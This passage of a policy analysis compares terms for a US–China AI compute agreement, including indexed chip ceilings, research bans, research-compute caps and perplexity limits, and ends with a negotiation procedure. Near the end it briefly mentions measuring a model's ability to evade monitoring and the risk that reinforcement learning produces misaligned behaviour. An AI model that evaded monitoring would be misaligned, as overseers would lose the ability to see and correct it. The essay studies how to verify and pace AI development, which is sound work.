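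R Street's objection is stronger against terms that depend on the multiplier, because better algorithms make compute three times as effective every year, and battleship tonnage did not improve that fast. R Street also warns that limits on American companies would let other countries catch up. That is true under an equal ceiling, and it is true of countries outside the deal. But under grandfathering, the smaller party stays at a tenth of its rival's compute, and its lag in time more than doubles.

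### Ceilings that fall as algorithms improve

An indexed ceiling divides the permitted chip stock by the efficiency multiplier. Write Â for the multiplier that the parties agree on and A for the true one. A side that starts with C units then has an effective compute of

C × A / Â.

If the estimate is right, effective compute stays constant. In the running example, the larger side's 10 units of physical compute fall to 3.3 after one year, 1.1 after two and 0.37 after three.

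The parties could cut both stocks by the same proportion, which keeps the ratio at 10 and the gap at 9. Or they could set one ceiling for both sides, starting at 10 and falling to the smaller side's single unit after 2.1 years. From then on, the two sides would have equal stocks, without the smaller side having bought any chips. A common ceiling therefore lets the larger side keep its lead temporarily, which makes it a possible answer to Goldstein and Salib.

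The date of parity depends on the agreed rate, not on how fast algorithms actually improve. If the ceiling falls by a factor of ĝ each year, the two stocks become equal after ln 10 / ln ĝ years. That is 3.3 years if the parties agree on a twofold annual gain and 1.3 years if they agree on sixfold. The larger side would keep its lead two years longer at the lower rate, so it will argue for a low figure. The smaller side will argue for a high one, which won't reduce its own stock until the ceiling falls to that level.

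Both sides could cite respectable research, because narrow estimates of algorithmic progress are near 3 and broad ones are near 10. The table shows the larger side's effective compute after three years if the parties agree on one rate but the true rate is different.

| True yearly gain | Agreed gain of 2 | Agreed gain of 3 | Agreed gain of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 34 | 10 | 1.3 |
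| 6 | 270 | 80 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,250 | 370 | 46 |

If the agreed figure for the yearly gain from algorithms is too low, the compute ceiling falls too slowly. With an agreed gain of 3 and a true gain of 6, the larger side passes the threshold of 30 after 19 months. If the figure is too high, both sides give up more compute than they need to. With an agreed gain of 6 and a true gain of 3, the larger side has 0.5% of its original chips after three years, instead of 3.7%.

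The true rate can also change. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. If algorithmic progress alone sped up that much, a threefold gain would become eightfold, and a schedule fixed in advance would fall behind within months.

Epoch AI measures the multiplier by combining the capability trend with data on training compute and estimating how much of the improvement came from better software. This works while companies keep releasing frontier models and the compute behind them is known. A strict ceiling would cut off the supply of such models. Inspectors could instead retrain a reference model every year, using the best methods available, and record how much compute it takes. But neither side would want to reveal a new method if doing so lowered its ceiling. And if one side's methods improved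 4.5-fold a year while both ceilings fell threefold, its effective compute would grow by 50% a year even though it obeyed the agreement.

The rule for deadlock may matter as much as the estimate. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of a technical body can change training limits at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless it is approved by the governing council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Either country could therefore restore the old limit by vetoing a lower one. An indexed ceiling would need the opposite default, in which scheduled cuts continue unless both sides vote to stop them.

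Hidden chips are the most serious problem, because cuts apply only to chips that inspectors know about. In the earlier example, 0.165 units were missing, or 1.5% of the combined stock. If both sides' stocks fell in proportion, better algorithms would raise the hidden chips' effective compute above the smaller side's after 1.6 years and above the larger side's after 3.7. Under grandfathering, the hidden chips would never catch up with either side. An indexed ceiling protects against a danger threshold only if inspectors find almost all the chips, and it gives a successful cheat a good chance of winning any first-mover prize.

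### One training limit and a ban on research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research instead of indexing the compute limit to algorithmic progress, because indexing would require inspectors to monitor ever smaller clusters. Their draft lets owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. If that allowance had to shrink by a factor of three each year, it would reach a single H100 in two and a half years.

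The draft has several limits, all the same for both countries:

- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- No one may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and nobody can recall those whose weights are public.
- Anyone planning a run above 10²² must submit the code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods from an approved list.

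The limit on unmonitored clusters fits these numbers, since sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners of larger clusters must move them into declared facilities within 120 days, but they keep the clusters and can run existing models on them. The council may also cap chip production so that no country can build up capacity and then leave. This partly addresses R Street's worry about a repeat of Japan's exit.

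The research ban covers work on better AI chips, on training spread across many small sites, and on methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It exempts applications such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues would restrict research partly because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals about two years of normal progress.

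This agreement is based on a danger threshold and accepts worse results on the other measures. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up the American lead in AI. In the running example, both sides would face the same training limit, but the larger side could still run ten times as many copies of existing models. If the ban worked, the absolute gap would stay at 9.

However, violations would matter more than under any chip limit. If the smaller side secretly kept improving its methods threefold a year while its rival obeyed, it would catch up in 2.1 years and have 27 units to its rival's 10 after three. It would need 26 units of hidden chips to get the same result with the original methods. If only the larger side cheated, the ratio would rise from 10 to 270 in three years. Even if ideas leaked on both sides and methods improved at just half the usual rate (on a log scale), the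 highest level would reach 52 in that time.

The approved list gives some protection, because a cheat would have to use its new methods where inspectors can't see. Inspectors could also use the runs they monitor to learn how far methods had advanced, which would provide data for an index. But about half the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, and the draft leaves clusters of 16 unmonitored, so the ban depends on watching people. Scher and colleagues propose interviews, whistleblower programmes and embedded auditors, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

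Without a research ban, checking a training limit gets harder every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which a data centre registers what its chips do and shows that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few to complete a forbidden run. Suppose the forbidden model takes 30 unit-years with base-date methods. The larger side would need its whole stock for a year to train it after one year of progress, but only 11% of its stock after three. Inspectors who could account for 90% of the chip-hours could therefore rule out a forbidden run for the first three years, but not much longer.

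Operators could physically restrict training by connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with links between groups fast enough to serve users but too slow for a large training run. According to the same work, progress in distributed training could weaken this method.

### Open research and monitored chips

*AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. The plan deals with the multiplier by publishing the research behind it. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and superintelligence is delayed from 2030 to 2040.

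Public research would make the multiplier easier to measure and remove most of the difference between the two sides' multipliers, so the ratio of effective compute would be close to the ratio of chips. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and whether anyone is withholding research. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A (2026)*, a third-party summary, says that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop and that the plan assumes about ten years before compute becomes impossible to track.

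Plan A allows high effective compute. Its chip stocks grow about 100-fold in the first few years, compared with the 27-fold gain from algorithms in a three-year chip freeze. If both sides' stocks grew in proportion, the gap in the running example would reach 900. Part of the rationale for allowing this is an expected stop before a danger threshold.

The larger side would naturally object that it was giving its secrets away. The AI Futures Project replies that whoever wins a race probably won't have much of a lead, and won't use it to slow down. The measured lags of three to ten months support the first part of that reply. The plan also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Each side meets this sufficiency threshold once it can destroy the other's data centres. If deterrence held, the ratio of chips would matter less, but the larger side would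 have to accept that its own data centres were vulnerable.

### A cap on the share of compute used for research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a plan that companies could begin sooner. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and development and 19% to serve customers. Companies would then move compute from this research to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this is probably too short to make AI safe and would use the year to negotiate Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

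A percentage cap preserves the ratio between the two sides' research compute, because it cuts both by the same factor. In the running example, lowering the share of compute used for research from 64% to 15% takes the larger side from 6.4 units of research compute to 1.5, and the smaller side from 0.64 to 0.15. With the illustrative exponent of 0.3 from earlier, the yearly gain falls from 3-fold to about 2-fold. With fixed stocks, the gap after three years would be 76 instead of 243.

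If stocks kept growing, the effect would wear off. At 2025's rate of growth, a tripling each year, 15% of the stock after 16 months would equal 64% of the original stock. This is close to the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean estimate, though their figure comes from a fuller analysis. A lasting slowdown would need a cap that fell every year or a freeze on stocks as well.

One advantage of the cap over scrapping is that companies keep their chips and can earn more from them. But inspectors must judge the purpose of each job, which is easy to dispute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that companies can't evade by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but that would leave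 no allowance for safety research or outside users. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up progress.

Serving customers is one difficult case, because a company can train on the conversations. Larsen and Dean count that share of compute separately. They also count work that benefits both capabilities and safety as capabilities work. Companies have begun to publish some of the data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. A government would presumably be harder to audit, especially if it ran military projects on the same chips.

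### Limits on measured capability

Setting a capability limit does not require estimating the multiplier. Most of the recent debate has been about a proxy for capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Under the proposal, developers would not go below a common perplexity limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. The proposal assumes a danger threshold, but nobody knows at what perplexity models become dangerous.

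Kaplan welcomed the idea and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, was that perplexity misses the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop the weaker model first.

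The other two objections concern incentives. A developer could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on initial training would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a higher risk of misaligned behaviour. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

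OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set near GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Since GPT-5.3, initial training has improved quickly again, so such a limit would restrict progress more now. Mowshowitz also points out that scores are hard to compare between companies, which use different training data and divide text into tokens differently.

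In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year. If the result also holds for closed models and in a world with a limit on perplexity, such a limit would at most halve the pace of improvement.

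Since a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 15 points, 6.9 points a year corresponds to a 2.9-fold yearly gain, with an interval of 2.1-fold to 4-fold. A perplexity limit with no limit on chips might therefore slow capability by about as much as the chip freeze in the running example. But these models came from a period when companies could also improve initial training. If companies had to put all their effort into later training, progress there could be faster.

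Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limit would be better than nothing, even though companies could game it. They give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch anything so crude, and would improve the standard as subtler tricks appeared. A neutral third party could also test every company on the same text, which would make the scores more comparable.

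Larsen and colleagues worry more about a sudden jump in progress if the limit ended and companies could use the algorithms they had held back. But they think this makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They would prefer to restrict algorithmic research too.

凤凰网 reports that, besides perplexity, Kaplan would measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the real dangers, but inspectors can't test a model until someone has trained it. They also have to confirm that the model they test is the one its owner uses. A capability limit is therefore better for restricting a model's use than for preventing its creation.

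### A procedure for choosing

The two sides' preferences depend on what each thinks advantage follows:

| What matters | Larger side's best term | Smaller side's best term |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | Grandfathered stocks | A lower ratio, however they reach it |
| Difference | Grandfathered stocks | Equal stocks, or a common indexed ceiling |
| Sufficiency threshold | Grandfathered stocks, if it wants to delay its rival | Enough chips to reach the threshold |
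| First-mover threshold | Grandfathered stocks | One strict limit for both |
| Danger threshold | A research ban, indexed ceiling or capability limit | The same |

Only a danger threshold gives both sides the same preference. A negotiator could work through the choice in this order:

1. Decide whether a danger threshold might lie within reach during the agreement. If so, reject any term that lets the highest level keep rising, unless the agreement will end or tighten before then.
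2. If danger seems distant, ask whether advantage follows the difference. If it does, the smaller side should refuse plain grandfathering unless the alternative is a race that would widen the gap faster.
3. If advantage follows the ratio, use a stock limit and negotiate over the ratio. The parties can leave the multiplier out of the text but should still check that their methods aren't diverging.
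4. If being first would be decisive, give both sides the same training limit. Grandfathering alone would lengthen the larger side's lead to 2.1 years.
5. If the smaller side needs a fixed capability for its defence, exempt enough compute for that purpose.
6. Remove every term that inspectors can't verify, and repeat the comparison with what remains.

A freeze holds up under the widest range of beliefs about ratios, absolute gaps and thresholds if it sets one training limit for both sides, restricts research, and lets both keep their existing chips to run permitted models. If the research restrictions work, the ratio stays at 10, the gap stays at 9, and nobody trains a model past the danger threshold. The smaller side can still run fewer copies, so it may want an end date or some of its rival's chips.

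If the parties can't verify the research restrictions, they should index the training limit rather than the chip stock. Overestimating the multiplier would then block some useful new models, but companies could keep using their chips to serve customers. That makes it easier to err on the side of safety by choosing a high rate. Legal chip stocks would also stay much larger than any hidden stock. Each new algorithm would still make hidden chips more effective, so the limit would mainly give the parties more time to find them.

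If inspectors can verify only the number of chips, grandfathering with a fixed end date is probably the most the two sides could agree on. It is suitable if advantage depends on the ratio and the danger threshold is well above 270 units. A negotiator who believes the threshold is closer to 30 units would have one year to agree on something stricter.
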